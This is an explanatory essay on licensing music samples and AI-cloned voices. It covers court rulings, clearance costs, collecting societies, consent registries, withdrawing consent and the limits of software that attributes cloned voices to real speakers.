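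The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on April 14, 2026. According to its *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and uses some of its characteristic elements in a recognizable "artistic or creative dialogue". This could be a tribute, a joke, or an open imitation of style, but not a concealed imitation. The musician need not have intended a pastiche, as long as someone who knows the original would recognize it as one.

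European producers can now sample fairly safely without a license if they make the sample unrecognizable or make it an obvious response to the original. A producer who borrows a recognizable drum loop because it sounds good still needs a license.

Many commentators welcomed the ruling as a victory for artistic reuse, but Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* (2026) describes it as settling the dispute only in part. The German court must still apply the test to "Nur mir". It has already noted a lower court's findings that the song engages artistically with the Kraftwerk rhythm, which is a good sign for Pelham. However, the exception can only cover uses after June 2021.

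### What clearing an album would cost

The best-known estimates of clearance costs come from *Creative License* (McLeod and DiCola 2011). *Creative License* estimates what it would cost to release two sample-heavy albums under the current licensing system. Public Enemy would have lost $4.47 on every copy of *Fear of a Black Planet*, and the Beastie Boys would have lost $7.87 on every copy of *Paul's Boutique* (as reported in Willey 2014).

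In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive*, McLeod explained that the two of them went through each record sample by sample and added up the likely fees. *Paul's Boutique* had sold about 2.5 million copies, so a loss of $7.87 on each would come to nearly $20 million. The book draws on interviews with more than 100 musicians, managers, lawyers and others.

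These figures are rough. Willey points out that too many factors affect the price for anyone to predict it accurately, and that the estimates use the prices for clearing every sample before release, when musicians must pay up front for an album that might not sell. The estimates also assume that the bands would have kept every sample, when in practice they would have dropped most of them or made a different record. Both albums are among the densest sample collages ever released, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of clearing a song with one sample. They do show that nobody could make *Paul's Boutique* as a commercial album at current prices.

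The owner of a sample may consider a few cents per copy modest, but these fees add up when an album needs permission from a hundred owners. *Since I Left You*, by the Australian group the Avalanches, contains more than 3,500 samples, according to The Music Network, and a clearance specialist had to negotiate terms for them.

Refusals to license samples do as much damage as high prices. De La Soul's debut stayed off streaming services while the group and its former label argued over who would pay for uncleared samples. After a new owner resolved the dispute, the group had to re-record several songs because rights holders "couldn't or wouldn't clear" the original samples, as Fordham IPLJ's *If We Want Good Music, We Need to Let People Sample Freely* (2023) recounts. Mac Miller's mixtape *Faces* likewise came to streaming in 2021 without many of its samples.

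Other musicians skip clearance and hope that nobody sues. Techdirt argues that people now make the more creative sampled music this way. Techdirt is a campaigning site critical of copyright law, but musicians do have an incentive to skip clearance. When small users can't afford to clear samples, few do, and the owners get neither payment nor a say in how their work is used.

### Listed prices and compulsory licenses

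Some companies have tried to spare musicians from clearing samples one by one. Tracklib, a Swedish service that opened to the public in 2018, offers existing recordings whose owners have agreed to sampling terms in advance. A musician picks a track, pays a listed fee and gives the owners a share of the new song's income. Splice, an American company, sells sounds recorded for sampling, with no royalties to pay later.

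These services work well for a musician who wants a good horn part and doesn't mind which one. They are less useful to someone who wants the horn part from a particular hit, because the hit's owners may not want to list it at a standard price.

A more radical proposal is a compulsory license, under which anyone could sample a released recording by paying a rate set by law. The United States already has one for cover versions. Once a recording of a song has been released, anyone may record their own version for a set fee if they keep the song's basic melody and fundamental character. Supporters of a similar license for sampling argue that the present system serves almost nobody, because musicians without a label can't afford clearance, those who could afford it avoid samples, and owners lose fees they might have collected.

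Established artists were among those who objected when the US Department of Commerce asked about a compulsory license. Steven Tyler of Aerosmith and his lawyer filed comments against it in 2014, and Don Henley and Sting were among the musicians who backed them. Their main concern was control, because under a compulsory license songwriters couldn't keep their work out of a song with a racist or violent message, or one they thought was bad. They also had money at stake. An owner who can refuse permission can charge far more for a famous hook than for an obscure drum fill, and it would be hard to reflect that difference in a rate set by law. The department decided against a compulsory license in 2016.

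A sample uses the original artist's performance, so listeners may associate that artist with the new song's message. Songwriters already put up with cover versions they hate, but a cover singer performs the song in their own voice. The objection to being associated with someone else's message is stronger for voice clones, because a clone can reproduce the artist's voice singing the new words.

### A narrator, a fan and a speech model

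Uses of cloned voices range from those resembling radio play to those resembling sampling, and where a use falls in that range can be surprising.

Suppose an audiobook publisher wants a clone of one narrator's voice to read a ten-hour memoir. This resembles sampling, because the publisher needs one voice for one purpose and the narrator may care what the book says. If negotiating the license takes $200 worth of everyone's time and the fee is $3,000, they can easily deal directly, and a collecting society would add little except perhaps a standard contract.

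One-by-one clearance is easier for cloned voices than for samples, though. *Paul's Boutique* was expensive because one album needed so many permissions, while most audiobooks need only one voice. The publisher can also hire somebody else if the narrator refuses or asks too much. Clearance might be difficult for an audio drama with twenty cloned actors, but even then the producer could recast a part, while the Avalanches could hardly replace a sample without changing the song.

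Suppose a video app wants to offer 500 narrators, each available immediately for a $5 clip. Nobody can spend $200 negotiating a $5 sale. The app needs a large catalog at short notice and doesn't much mind if a few narrators are missing, so it is in roughly the same position as a radio station. A society could be useful to this buyer, even though the narrators and their voices are the same as before. Tracklib is probably a closer model than ASCAP, because rights owners on Tracklib agree terms for particular recordings and get a share of particular songs.

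A fan-made cover is harder to place. Suppose a fan uses voice conversion to make a famous singer perform another artist's song, and posts it. US law lets people record covers at a set rate, though a video would need a separate license. The voice is harder to license. A fan who wants Drake doesn't want a catalog of 10,000 singers, and Drake may not want his voice used for this song, or by strangers at all. In that way the cover resembles a sample of a famous hook. The limit on prices that the *Bridgeport* court described wouldn't work here either, because the cheaper substitute for a singer's voice is an imitation, and an AI imitation is what the license covers.

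But voice cloning is much more like radio in the number of people involved. If a million fans want one singer's voice, that singer has to deal with a million people making small, short-lived uses. A collecting society doesn't reduce that number, since each fan would still need a license from somebody. A platform could reduce it by buying one license that covers all its users, just as a station's license covers every DJ who works there.

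A singer may not need a collecting society to license her voice to everyone. In April 2023 the musician Grimes invited anyone to use an AI version of her voice in exchange for half the royalties on any successful song. She kept the option of having songs with really toxic lyrics taken down. Even an artist unusually relaxed about cloning wanted to be able to refuse some songs, which a pure blanket license wouldn't allow.

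Most singers will be less generous, and the history of sampling suggests that fans who can't get permission, or would have to wait six weeks for it, will make the cover anyway with free software. A society or platform that wants fans to pay therefore has to grant permission almost immediately. It can do that for singers who have set their terms in advance, but not for those who want to hear each song first.

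A general speech model looks the most like radio, because the developer wants an enormous number of voices and no particular one. If the model works as intended, no speaker will be recognizable in the result, so speakers have less reason to demand a say over each use. Music publishers already have a similar deal. The NMPA, the trade association of American music publishers, has announced a license with the AI music company Udio that its president called the first industry-wide agreement between publishers and a major AI music company.

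Carrying this over to voices has two problems. The first is that a society saves the most when there are both many owners and many users. With 100 users and 10,000 owners, it cut the number of agreements by a factor of 99, but the factor can't be larger than the smaller of the two groups. If five developers want to train on 50 million speakers, separate licensing takes 250 million agreements and a society takes 50,000,005, only a fivefold saving. The society would still have to enroll the speakers, which is the expensive part, and ASCAP has only 1.1 million members after more than a century.

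The second is bargaining power. Between them, BMI and ASCAP cover about 92 percent of the musical works performed in the United States, so a station that wants to play hits can hardly avoid both. A society of 10,000 speakers would have 0.02 percent of the 50 million, and a developer that didn't like its price could leave them all out. Udio made its deal after settling copyright suits with Universal and Warner, two of the biggest music companies, and the publishers had catalogs that it could not easily replace. Most people who have talked in a YouTube video have no such catalog and, so far, no clear legal claim over training.

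Professional narrators are better placed. If 10,000 of them each supplied ten hours, a society could offer 100,000 hours of clean speech with matching scripts and signed permissions. That is 2 percent of the amount used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, but the audio is much better than what a developer can scrape from the web, and some developers might pay for it even where the law doesn't require them to. The narrators would probably have to make new recordings, since publishers usually own the audiobooks the narrators have already recorded.

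## Recording and respecting each person's consent

A blanket license saves work because users don't have to ask each owner about each use. Many people would want to be asked before someone used a clone of their voice, so a collecting society for voices would need some way to get each member's consent. It could keep a record of what each member allows and require customers to check it before they generate anything. Songwriters' societies already let members refuse one type of customer, political campaigns.

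### Songs at political rallies

ASCAP and BMI sell political campaigns a license that covers their events wherever they take place. It works much like a radio station's blanket license, except that songwriters and publishers can withdraw their songs from a particular campaign. When the Rolling Stones objected to Donald Trump's use of their music in 2020, BMI told his campaign that its license no longer covered the band's songs.

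Withdrawing a song from a license doesn't always stop its use. Isaac Hayes's estate sued Trump in 2024, saying his campaign kept playing "Hold On, I'm Coming" after BMI had removed the song from the campaign's license. A federal judge ordered the campaign to stop using the song while the case went on, but did not make it take down existing videos.

A society for voices could copy this exclusion fairly easily, because it would know its customers and could refuse to supply a member's voice to political parties or gambling companies. Songwriters usually object after a campaign has played their song, but a narrator needs to refuse in advance, because millions of voters may have heard her clone endorse a candidate by the time she hears it.

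The society would therefore have to verify each member's identity, list the uses they permit, give that list to voice-cloning companies, make sure the companies check it, and update it when a member changes their mind.

### Proving who is speaking

People in the United States and the European Union can already file a record of this kind for free. RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, opened its Human Consent Registry in June 2026. Users verify their identity and provide their name, profession and a website or social media account, according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness From*. They then choose what AI systems may do with their identity, including their voice, and receive an ID that AI companies can look up.

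If an impostor registered as a well-known narrator and chose "allowed", the false record would do more harm than an empty one, because a company that cloned the narrator's voice could say it had checked. A passport check would stop most impostors, but it wouldn't show that the voice in an uploaded file belongs to the person on the passport.

A live recording helps confirm that the person giving consent is the speaker. In its published answers to the British government's consultation, *Consultation on AI and Copyright*, a voiceover business proposes a national database of voices and a unique "challenge phrase" that speakers must record before anyone can clone them. Alania-2, the Turkish system, already includes a similar step. A thief who has only an old audiobook wouldn't have a recording of the narrator saying the phrase, but could clone the narrator's voice with free software and generate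 one. The check would therefore also need to detect synthetic speech or take place on a video call.

Someone who has lost her speech to illness can't read a phrase aloud, but she has one of the best reasons to want a clone and may have only old recordings to make it from. The society would have to accept other proof from her, and impostors would try to use the same exception.

Singers who have died can't read phrases either. If a singer's children disagree about cloning his voice, the society has to work out which of them controls the right, probably from a will or a court document. The safest rule would be to treat a dispute as a refusal until they settle it. The record also needs an end date, which depends on the law that applies.

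A parent would normally decide for a child, and may also be the one who gets the money. Permission given for a nine-year-old should lapse at 18 at the latest, as the NO FAKES Act would require of a license. The child's voice will also have changed by then, so software may fail to match the adult to the old recording.

The Human Consent Registry also accepts choices made through agents, guilds and managers. This is convenient for film stars, but performers change agents, so the society has to check that an agent still represents the performer.

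### Choosing the uses

The registry lets each person mark a use as "allowed", "prohibited" or "allowed with terms". The last option means that the user must meet conditions, such as asking permission, giving credit or paying.

One color for a whole voice is too crude for most professionals. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), an article from an American law firm, separates permission to train a model from permission to use what the model produces, and treats what users may ask for as a further question. A narrator might let a developer train on her recordings but not let its customers request her voice by name. She might also want different rules for different products:

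| Use of her voice | Her choice | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general speech model | Allowed with terms | Pays the society's fee |
| Product videos under three minutes | Allowed with terms | Accepts the standard license |
| Audiobooks | Allowed with terms | Sends her the book first |
| Political or medical claims | Prohibited | Chooses another voice |

This example restores case-by-case permission only for audiobooks, where she cares about the text and the fee is large enough to justify her reading it. The society can approve other uses quickly, although the NO FAKES Act might still require her to sign each license.

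The record labels' deals with AI music services also give artists a choice about their voices. Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025, and Warner reached agreements with Udio and Suno the following month. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, had told staff that the company would not license a model that used an artist's voice without their consent. Warner announced that its artists and songwriters would control whether and how Suno used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music.

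Warner's promise concerns the music that Suno's users generate. It doesn't clearly let a singer keep her old recordings out of training, and her label may own those recordings. Even if she refused to let anyone request her voice, the model could still be trained on every album she had made.

SourceAudio, a music-licensing company, also asks owners for consent to AI training. It shows them the price and permitted uses of each proposed deal and lets them decide whether to join, according to its announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy, *SourceAudio Establishes the First Scalable, Fully Cleared AI Music Dataset Licensing Marketplace*. The company said its May 2025 deals brought participating artists and publishers more than $1.35 million in new annual revenue. Case-by-case consent is practical here because training deals are few and large. A narrator could review one such proposal a month, but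 not 10,000 requests for $5 clips.

Collecting societies are starting to try this themselves. SOCAN, the Canadian songwriters' society, has agreed to test a system from the start-up Musical AI that turns members' opt-in choices into structured data, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). SOCAN has more than 200,000 members, so the test could show how many songwriters make a choice.

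Two parties may also have a claim to the same voice. An actor might prohibit clones of her own voice while the studio that owns the cartoon character she voices allows them. RSL Media plans to add a separate category for characters, which it defines to include their voices (RSL Media, 2026). Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) notes that the standard behind the registry does not specify how to handle studio-owned characters or jointly owned works. A society could require both parties to agree, which would protect the actor but also let either one block a use.

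### Consent buried in contracts

A registry entry won't help much if the person has already signed a contract that allows cloning. In *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors, with 4 to 20 years of experience, about how actors come to sign such contracts.

One actor described a contract with a clause allowing voice replication in "Exhibit A", an attachment that the publisher signed and the actor never saw. Others said clients assumed that an email thread gave them full rights. Another participant, the original male voice of a big technology company's assistant, had signed a contract without having a lawyer review it. The contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting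 his voice to other businesses, which used it in commercials, explainer videos and a video game. He received no extra pay.

Refusals also sometimes failed to reach developers. One actor's video game contract included a "No-AI" clause, but the developers never saw it and synthesized the voice. Several participants believed that clients had used their audition recordings without hiring them, and they had no way to trace what happened to a file after sending it.

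The study shows that consent can fail in quite different ways, but it can't show how common these failures are, because its 20 participants chose to take part and described their own experiences. A consent record that the game developers' software had to check might have prevented the "No-AI" mistake. It would not have freed the man who voiced the assistant from a contract he had knowingly signed, even if he had not understood what it would come to cover.

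Some of the actors now add to their contracts a standard AI rider written by the National Association of Voice Actors. A collecting society could go further by asking new members for their existing contracts and warning customers about rights those members have already given away. This would take a lot of staff time. Members may not have kept the paperwork, and those who never saw Exhibit A couldn't provide it.

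A registry could also create new pressure on performers to consent. Venable warns that a company controlling distribution could refuse to hire performers unless they grant broad AI permissions. A performer's record would then show "allowed with terms" but not how little choice she had.

### Getting the choice to developers

Sony Music wrote to about 700 AI developers and streaming services in May 2024 to reserve its rights, and Warner Music sent its own letter in July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *SoundExchange to launch registry for rightsholders to declare whether or not they*. A small label can't easily contact that many companies, and a session singer certainly can't.

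In September 2024, SoundExchange, the society that collects royalties from American internet radio, announced a shared registry where owners would declare whether developers could train on their recordings and developers could check before copying anything (SoundExchange, 2024). The registry identifies each recording by its International Standard Recording Code. SoundExchange's catalog has more than 126 million recordings. *SoundExchange Launches Global AI Sound-Recording Registry* (PTN Insider Report, 2025), a newsletter article, says the registry had launched by October 2025 and that owners can also signal that they are willing to negotiate a license.

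The declarations matter most in the European Union, where the exception for text and data mining lets developers copy works for training unless the owner has reserved the rights. SoundExchange says US law requires no such reservation. *AI Rights Reservation*, guidance from WIN, the international body for independent labels, also says developers need a license whether or not owners have reserved their rights, but it advises owners to state their position as an extra guarantee.

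The SoundExchange registry covers recordings, not voices, and the recording's owner, often a label, makes the choice. A podcast guest's voice usually has no recording code, and neither does a ten-second clip that someone has copied from a song and renamed. A society for voices therefore couldn't rely on this database with only an added field for voices.

The Human Consent Registry records the person's own choice, but no major AI developer appears to have promised to check it. The registry's operator is now called the Human Consent Foundation. The 12 supporters listed on its home page, *Protect Human Creativity*, are ten film people, the talent agency CAA and the Music Artists Coalition. The co-chief executive of Flawless, which makes AI tools for film, praised the registry in its launch announcement, RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch*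 (2026), but did not commit to using it. The home page doesn't give the number of registrations, so it is hard to tell whether developers would find many people in the registry.

AI companies have been more willing to accept a signal for websites. In October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single training opt-out in robots.txt, a file that sets out how automated visitors may use a site, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) reports that publishers previously needed separate commands for different bots.

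This is encouraging for people who run their own websites, but it does little for a narrator whose audiobooks are on a publisher's site, because only the publisher can edit the file. Such a file is also much easier for a company to honor than a registry of people, because the company's software reads one file at a known address. To use a registry, the company must first work out who is speaking in each recording.

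Too many registries could be as bad as too few. Venable lists several competing ways to signal AI permissions, including Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force. If a person has chosen "allowed" in one registry and "prohibited" in another, a developer will be tempted to rely on whichever is more convenient. A sensible rule would have developers follow the stricter choice until the person resolves the conflict.

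A signal also isn't a license, so a narrator who chooses "allowed with terms" still needs someone to agree the terms and collect the money. RSL Collective, which maintains the web standard that RSL Media built on, told a House of Lords committee in January 2026 that opt-outs alone can't sustain creators, who also need a practical way to offer licenses and get paid. The Human Consent Foundation describes itself as "not a licensing organization". A collecting society could agree the terms and collect the money, using the registry for the consent record.

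### Checking before the software speaks

Suppose a customer uploads a clip to a cloning service and claims it is his own voice. The service could compare the clip with the recording he made when he registered, which is fairly easy. To find out whether he is cloning somebody else, it would have to compare the clip with every voice in the database.

With a large database, even accurate software will find many wrong matches. If it mistakes one stranger in 10,000 for the speaker, a search through a million registered voices will produce about 100 false matches per clip. A search through a society's 10,000 narrators would produce about one. The service could ask for more proof whenever it found a match, but honest customers would soon tire of this. Setting the software to flag fewer matches would miss more people who submit someone else's voice without consent.

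Two people can sound alike, and one may consent when the other refuses. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the product, complained that it sounded eerily like her. OpenAI said that Sky was another actress speaking in her natural voice. If that is right, a database that blocked every voice resembling Johansson's would have denied the other actress the job. But checking only names would have let through an actual imitation labeled "Sky". The society would need people to review such cases, using evidence of how the company chose and directed the speaker.

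The script also needs checking against the narrator's exclusions. Text-to-speech software receives the script before it makes any sound, so a language model could do this in a second or two at very little cost. This solves part of the problem with blanket licenses for voices, because nobody has to read every script. The check works less well when the meaning depends on the setting. For example, "I haven't felt this good in years" is harmless in a radio play but is a medical claim in an advertisement for pills. The customer would therefore have to state the recording's purpose, and the society would have to check some of the finished recordings.

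All of this happens only if the service cooperates. Someone running Qwen3-TTS at home doesn't have to check a registry, and a registry has no legal force by itself. Its records can still be useful as evidence in a dispute. *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU for AI systems* (Newman, 2026) reports that RSL Media's registry would generate timestamped records of consent and of later uses. The timestamps matter because a company that made an advertisement before the narrator withdrew permission is in a very different position from one that made it afterward.

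Registries also create a privacy risk. A narrator who wants fewer companies to hold her voice may have to give a clean sample to another one. Gizmodo cautions that people who use the Human Consent Registry are already giving a lot of personal data to a third party. A database of verified voices would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to clone them.

### Changing the answer later

Choices can expire without the person noticing. Rijo reports that websites using two older commands to keep their content out of Microsoft's AI training will lose that protection on March 1, 2027, unless they switch to a new one. A society should warn members well before their choices expire and treat an expired refusal as still in force.

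The effect of withdrawing consent depends on what the company has kept. If an audiobook publisher licenses one narrator's clone and runs it on its own servers, it can delete the reference recording, the list of numbers that describes her voice and any version of the model it has adjusted to sound like her. The publisher cannot then generate new chapters from that clone.

A general speech model is harder to change. Training on each recording slightly adjusts a huge number of values inside the model, and recordings of other speakers adjust the same values, so the model has no separate part for each speaker that an engineer could remove. The British voiceover business wants developers to delete refused recordings from their datasets and their models. A developer can quickly delete files from a dataset, but the surest way to remove their effect on a model is to train it again without them, which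 could be expensive to do for one speaker.

Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that alter a trained model so it no longer reproduces chosen speakers. These methods cost less than retraining the model from scratch, but they don't guarantee that every trace of a voice is gone, and a developer has to apply them to each model it still uses. A filter that blocks customers' requests for the person's voice costs even less, but it doesn't undo the training.

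Even perfectly removing the narrator's recordings from the training data might not give her what she wants, because Qwen3-TTS can clone voices that were not in its training data. If she wants to stop clones, she needs the check before generation. Withdrawal from training mainly matters if she objects to helping build the system or wants to be paid for it.

Once a company publishes a model, people can keep copies that the company can't change. They can also keep finished audio. When Udio moved toward a closed service in October 2025, it switched off downloads, then gave subscribers 48 hours to save songs they had already made. Udio can't delete those files from their computers. Sharma and colleagues describe voice data as nearly impossible to trace or retract once it is in models and has spread across platforms.

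A society should therefore tell members plainly what withdrawing consent can and cannot do. It could promise that customers will stop generating new speech in the member's voice within a day, delete the member's stored recordings within a month and leave that voice out of the next model they train, but it could not promise to recall audiobooks that people have already bought. Members who might change their minds would do better to grant one-year licenses for a clone that stays on one company's servers.

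### Who ends up included

An opt-in scheme includes only people who say yes, while an opt-out scheme includes everyone who hasn't said no. Most people won't respond, either because they don't know about the scheme or because they don't take the time, so the two rules would give different results.

Suppose that a scheme concerns 1,000 speakers, of whom 600 would agree if asked and 400 would refuse. The number it includes depends heavily on how many hear about it and respond:

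| Share who respond | Default | Speakers included | Included against their wishes | Willing but left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Opt-in | 60 | 0 | 540 |
| 10 percent | Opt-out | 960 | 360 | 0 |
| 90 percent | Opt-in | 540 | 0 | 60 |
| 90 percent | Opt-out | 640 | 40 | 0 |

When few people respond, opt-in produces a small catalog. Opt-out produces a large one, but more than a third of the speakers in it would have refused. Those included against their wishes are likely to be the people with the least time and advice, such as part-time narrators without agents or people who speak little English. Opt-in favors people who have agents and unions to explain the forms.

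The voiceover business told the British government that an opt-out would leave artists constantly monitoring how others used their work. Developers could answer that opt-in would exclude hundreds of willing speakers in this example, and that a model trained on the rest might learn fewer accents. That is a serious problem for a general speech model but a much smaller one for a licensed replica, because the customer can hire another narrator.

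Under an opt-out, a society could also collect fees for the voices of people it cannot pay. In the 10 percent example, 900 of the 960 speakers included never responded, so the society may have no address or bank details for them. A society can reach professional narrators through agents, unions and casting sites, so an opt-in would leave out few who are willing, without treating silence as consent. Neither default would work well for the millions of people who have talked in online videos, since few of them would respond.

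## Detecting cloned voices and what monitoring costs

A collecting society has to find out who is using its members' voices, even if it knows exactly what those members allow. Otherwise it can't bill companies that should have bought a license, or pay the right members when companies do buy one. Songwriters' societies have spent a century learning to count songs cheaply, but their methods rely on people playing the same songs repeatedly, and a voice clone can say something new every time.

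### How societies count songs

Even when radio stations send in their playlists, processing them costs money, so a society has to decide when to count every play and when to sample. *About the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers*, an old description of ASCAP's methods, gives a sensible rule, which is to count every performance in a medium if the data costs a small enough share of what that medium pays, and otherwise to sample. The sample covers every region, time of day and type of station, and the more a station pays, the more often ASCAP samples it.

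Sampling works well for hits and badly for obscure songs. Suppose a society samples 5 percent of airtime. A song with 10,000 plays will turn up about 500 times, enough to estimate its plays closely. A song with ten plays has a 60 percent chance of not turning up, and if it turns up once, the society credits it with 20 plays. Its writer gets the right amount on average, but any one payment depends largely on chance. A narrator whose cloned voice is used in a few short videos a year would be in the same position.

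Computers have made fuller counts affordable. BMI (2004) announced that it had added data from two monitoring companies, covering hundreds of stations, to its existing sample and signed a deal with Shazam, whose software recognizes recordings automatically. BMI now monitors a large share of its commercial stations continuously and scales up the results to cover the rest, according to BMI's *U.S. Radio Royalties*. A popular song counts as a feature performance if it plays for at least 60 seconds with no other sound on the air.

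Television stations and societies also need to know how many people heard the music. TVMLC, the committee that negotiates music licenses for local television stations, measures this in units of one minute of music reaching one viewer, so ten minutes reaching one viewer count the same as one minute reaching ten. The committee gets the minutes from program schedules and cue sheets, which list the music in each program, and the number of viewers from Nielsen's ratings. It too relies on a sample, because collecting daily data for every station would be impractical.

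Monitoring is weakest in bars and restaurants. BMI (2025) processes data on trillions of performances a year but concedes that its estimates for these businesses can be imperfect, because they don't have to report what they play. It argues that if the government wants better figures, the businesses should do the extra work. An association of independent venues cited its own unpublished study, in which the performers on stage had written 94 percent of the songs played in small venues. Many of those performers belonged to no society, so they get nothing from the fees the venues pay. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarized the association's comments for Congress. The association wants lower fees, so its figure deserves some caution, but a society that doesn't know what is played has to divide the money using data from somewhere else.

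### Content ID

Automatic monitoring has gone furthest on YouTube, whose Content ID system dates from 2007. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), explains how it works. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a recording. Software reduces the copy to an audio fingerprint, a compact summary of its pattern of sound, and does the same for every uploaded video. If the fingerprints match, YouTube follows the owner's advance instruction, which may be to block the video, track its views or collect its advertising revenue. If no recording matches, the software compares melodies, which can catch a cover version.

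YouTube's Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, up 14 percent in a year, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rights owners used it. They chose to take the revenue from more than 90 percent of the videos they claimed, and by the end of 2024 the system had paid owners over $12 billion. Anyone who wants a collecting society for voices would want a similar system for voices.

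Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2025 claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67 percent of those disputes. The low dispute rate could mean that nearly all the claims are right, or that most people don't bother to object. To test this, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded music whose copyright status they already knew. Nearly half of the uploads that should have drawn no claim drew one. A low dispute rate is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, although the result doesn't mean that half of all claims are wrong, since most popular music on YouTube has an owner.

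The matching software was generally accurate, and many of the wrong claims came from incomplete or unverified ownership records. For example, YouTube doesn't ask owners when a copyright expires, so it relies on them to withdraw claims on old works. Content ID also flagged about 90 percent of the works from major labels but only about half of the others. A society for voices would have the same problem with ownership records if it let people register voices without proving whose they were.

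While an uploader and an owner dispute a claim, YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue and later pays it to whoever wins. A society could usefully hold a license fee in the same way when two narrators both say that a clone is theirs.

### Why fingerprints miss clones

Content ID can find only recordings and melodies that it has on file. *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that a fake Eminem track called "I'm Back", with almost 12 minutes of AI imitation, went viral on YouTube in September 2026. If the track used no existing recording or tune, Content ID had nothing to match it with, even though Eminem's fans would know at once whom it imitated. For the same reason, Content ID would miss a cloned narrator reading a new script.

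Once somebody has identified a clone, a platform can still use fingerprinting to find other copies by adding that file to its database. A society could also fingerprint the finished recordings that its paying customers make and use the fingerprints to count plays, much as it would for a song. To find a clone that nobody has reported, the society needs speaker attribution, which uses software to identify the real person a recording sounds like.

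Speaker attribution starts with a speaker encoder, like the one in Qwen3-TTS, which converts a recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding depends little on the words spoken. Developers train the encoder so that recordings of the same person produce similar embeddings and recordings of different people produce different ones.

To enroll a narrator, the society runs several of her recordings through the encoder and averages the results. It then runs the suspect clip through the same encoder and compares the clip's list with every member's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and compares the directions of the arrows:

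similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the suspect clip is (0.6, 0.8), Anna's average is (0.8, 0.6) and Ben's is (0.96, 0.28). All three arrows have length 1. Anna scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and Ben scores 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80, so Anna is the closer match.

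The society also needs a threshold, because some member is always the closest match, even if the clip imitates a person who never joined. At a threshold of 0.90, the society flags the clip as a possible clone of Anna, but at 0.97 it reports no match. A lower threshold catches more clones but also wrongly accuses more people. Developers often start from the equal error rate, the setting at which the software rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. They usually find this setting using real speech.

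### A test on 1,168 voice actors

Professional voice actors have the most obvious reason to join a society for voices, and they are unusually hard for software to tell apart. For *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) collected about 63 hours of speech from 1,168 Japanese voice actors, mostly from samples on talent agencies' websites, and cut it into 56,568 clips of three to four seconds. Kato then tested eight encoders on the clips, alone and in combination.

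In one test, which used only real speech, the software had to match each clip to the right actor among several hundred. Kato tried several statistical methods of re-ranking the candidates, but the best combination of encoders still picked the wrong actor 2.6 percent of the time. The software could compare a clip with others from the same source recording. When it could use only the actor's other recordings, the error rate rose to 13.0 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to a society, because a suspect clip won't come from the session in which the narrator enrolled.

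Detection is difficult partly because one actor may perform as a calm narrator, a small child and a monster. Yamamoto and colleagues, cited by Kato, studied ten actresses and found an equal error rate of 2.6 percent when the actresses kept to one style and 25.1 percent when they changed styles. Moving the threshold doesn't help when the software ranks the wrong actor first.

Kato then cloned 120 of the actors with Seed-VC, a voice conversion system, and compared the clones with a database of about 1,100 actors. A generic encoder trained on English speech missed 32 percent of the clones, scoring them below the threshold for a match with the actor they copied. For 19 percent, the top match was a different actor whose score cleared the threshold.

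The encoder could identify whose voice had been cloned. It nearly always placed clones of the same actor next to each other, but the whole group was some distance from the actor's real recordings. A threshold that suits real speech therefore doesn't suit clones. A society could set its threshold using clones instead, but this distance varies between cloning systems, so it would have to keep testing new systems as they came out.

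The most worrying result is that the software can mistake people outside the database for actors in it. Kato cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who weren't in the database, using Seed-VC and a text-to-speech system called Irodori-TTS. The software should have returned "no match" for every clone, but with the generic encoder it matched 54 percent of the Seed-VC clones and 46 percent of the Irodori-TTS clones to an actor in the database. It did the same with 49 percent of the freelancers' real recordings, so cloning wasn't the main cause. With 1,100 trained voices in the database, many strangers will sound close enough to one of them to be matched.

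An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors did much better. It wrongly matched 14 percent of Seed-VC clones and 18 percent of Irodori-TTS clones of actors outside the database to someone in it. For clones of actors who were in the database, it chose the wrong actor in 1.5 to 10 percent of cases, depending on the cloning system. About a fifth of the actors in the study had also been in this encoder's training data, but it also did better on the others. A society would therefore probably need to pay for an encoder suited to its own members and their languages.

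Even voices that copy nobody can cause false matches. Kato had a system invent 60 voices from written descriptions. The specialized encoder matched 12 percent of them to a real actor, and the generic encoder flagged 17 percent. A company that had avoided cloning anyone could still get a bill. The two encoders never flagged the same invented voice, so requiring them to agree might remove many false matches, though it would also miss more clones.

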